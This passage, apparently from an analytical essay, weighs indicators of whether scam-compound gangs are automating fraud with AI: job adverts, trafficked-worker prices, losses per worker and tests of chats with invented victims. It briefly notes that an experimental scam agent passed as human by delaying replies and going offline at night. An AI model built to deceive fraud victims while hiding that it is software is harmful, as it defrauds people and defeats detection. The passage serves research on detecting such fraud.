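Job advertisements could show which tasks gangs are automating. If gangs stopped advertising for chatters but kept looking for video models and closers, software would probably be taking over the grooming. If they stopped advertising for closers too, software might also be taking over extraction. But gangs might also stop advertising because Telegram had closed their channels, or because unemployed scammers were already coming to them. Advertisements for engineers may be the earliest sign of automation. The one for SCRM Champion appeared in 2024, and C4ADS published its analysis of the finished product in February 2026.

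The price of trafficked workers should fall if gangs need fewer of them. It could also fall because a raid had put thousands of scammers out of work, so investigators would also need to know how many people gangs were buying. A falling price would suggest lower demand if sales also fell, but a glut of workers if sales rose. Separate prices for beginners and experienced scammers would help, since AI might replace one group and make the other more valuable. AFP's source mentioned sales for up to $70,000, but one scammer's figure is not enough to set a baseline.

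Estimates of losses per worker are hard to trust, partly because the number of workers is uncertain. Marketplace puts American losses at $10 billion a year, which is about $33,000 per worker if there are 300,000 workers, or $25,000 if there are 400,000, as Frank on Fraud assumes. Sources also differ on whom the 300,000 includes. GI-TOC (2026), a research group on organised crime, uses it for people trafficked into the compounds, while the UN uses it for everyone working there.

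Losses per worker could rise because AI was making each worker more productive, but also because raids had reduced the workforce or victims were reporting more of their losses. C4ADS notes that Americans' reported losses to all fraud more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, mostly before LLMs were common in the compounds, so even a doubling needn't involve AI. Losses per worker could also fall while AI improved, since Amerhauser and Goodwin suggest that growing awareness may leave gangs with fewer potential victims. Better headcounts would help, and AI companies may have some of the data, since OpenAI found one scam centre, probably in Myanmar, using ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places.

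The share of scam chats in which the scammer behaves like software is the best of these measures for detecting full automation. Researchers could run the same set of invented victims every year, as Spokoyny and colleagues did in 2025, and look for scammers who answer at all hours or never seem busy with anyone else. Some of these scammers would be people pasting in ChatGPT's replies, or several workers sharing an account. A well-built agent would also be hard to spot, since Gressel's agent waited before replying and went offline at night. A clear rise would therefore be much stronger evidence of growing automation than a flat line would be of its absence.

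Investigators running such a study would learn most after an invented victim agreed to invest, when a human closer normally takes over. If the chat still behaved like software through the fake profits, the victim's objections and the demand for a fee, and investigators could confirm that nobody was typing, they would have the observation that raises a forecaster's probability from 50 to 93 per cent.
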